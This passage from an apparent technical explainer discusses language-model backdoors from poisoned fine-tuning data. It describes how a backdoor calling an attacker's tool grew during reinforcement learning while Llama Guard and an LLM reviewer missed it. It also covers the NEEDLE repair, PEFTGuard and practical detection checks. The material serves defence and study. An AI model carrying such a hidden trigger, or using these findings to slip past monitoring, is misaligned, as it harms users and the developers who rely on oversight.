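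If a model calls the tool on 0.1% of prompts, a test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of finding no calls. Reinforcement learning samples many more responses. One training run on Claude Haiku 4.5 produced roughly 41,000, which would include about 41 tool calls at the same rate, even before training increased it. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average, and answers from the attacker's tool usually did.

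On Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA, the rate stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Accuracy on the other question sets rose from about 10% to 30% during the run, so developers watching only accuracy would have thought training was going well. But a model with less poison in its fine-tuning data showed no increase in the rate after 600 steps.

Standard monitoring missed the behaviour. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses from the Claude run, but none of the 13 was a call to the attacker's tool. A language model prompted to review the transcripts flagged 22, one of them correctly.

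Reinforcement learning can also leave a strong backdoor in place. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), attack success on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent was 94.8% after fine-tuning and 96.2% after 12 steps of reinforcement learning. That run was much shorter than those of Lai and colleagues, so it doesn't show what longer training would do.

The effect of flipped class labels is less likely to grow in this way, because wrong answers normally earn less reward. The danger would be greater if the reward came from flipped preference labels.

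### Repairing a poisoned model

If the adapter is still a separate file, the simplest remedy is to stop using it. Repair matters when someone has merged the adapter into the model or wants to keep what the adapter learned from clean data.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, propose a repair called NEEDLE for cases where the defender already knows the trigger. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction $b$, scaled to length 1. Simply removing this direction can also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions associated with refusal, the columns of a matrix $R$, and takes the part of $b$ at right angles to them:

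$$u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

It then changes each chosen output matrix $W$ in the middle and later layers to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The new matrix's output has no component along the backdoor direction, because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^2$ gives $b^{\top}W' = 0$. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because $R^{\top}u = 0$. A further adjustment corrects for edits in earlier layers.

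Kim and colleagues tested six LoRA backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The backdoors made the models produce an insult, a refusal or a line of code containing a secret key.

| Average attack success | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| The same examples with the trigger added to each prompt | 29.4% | 29.6% |
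| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered general ability by less than 1% on average. It increased harmful responses by 4 percentage points on Gemma and reduced them by about the same amount on Qwen. It was least effective against backdoors that cause refusals, because the planted behaviour overlaps with the behaviour NEEDLE is meant to preserve. One such backdoor still succeeded 15.5% of the time on Qwen, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning with the trigger in each prompt.

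None of the backdoors in this study flipped class labels. The results also cover only the known trigger, but related phrases can activate a backdoor too, as they did in Lelle's classifiers.

A defender may be able to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In the PEFTGuard study, blending a film-review classifier's backdoored weights with the original pretrained ones, then fine-tuning on clean reviews, reduced attack success from 100% to 7.2%, compared with 4.6% without any attack. Accuracy fell by less than one point.

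### Practical checks

A record of where each label came from makes some attacks easy to find. An altered copy of a published dataset, such as the BRCA1 measurements, won't match the original. For crowdsourced data, a record of who supplied each label lets a developer compare annotators and recheck all the work of any annotator whose labels look suspicious.

Relabelling a random sample can reveal flips that follow a pattern, which RACT and neighbour checks may miss. The new annotators shouldn't see the existing labels. Sampling each domain separately makes it much easier to detect flips concentrated in one domain. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 reviews includes 1,000 hotel reviews, and an attacker flips the labels on 50 of those hotel reviews. A random sample of 100 reviews from the whole dataset has a 39% chance of including a flipped label, while a sample of 100 hotel reviews has a 99% chance.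 Honest annotators also disagree, so the warning sign is an unusually high error rate in one domain, or errors that mostly go in one direction.

Relabelling a random sample is much less useful against a backdoor that relies on a few poisoned examples in a large dataset. If 250 of a million examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including one or more of them.

Reporting test results separately for each domain would expose reversed predictions in a domain such as BRCT, provided the test labels come from a source the attacker couldn't alter. This check would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the test data.

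Developers should keep the base model because Localize-and-Detect can't work without it. They should also repeat their checks after merging adapters or training further, and log the model's calls to outside services. During reinforcement learning, a sudden rise in calls to one unfamiliar address would have revealed the backdoor that Lai and colleagues planted, even though the answers were getting better.
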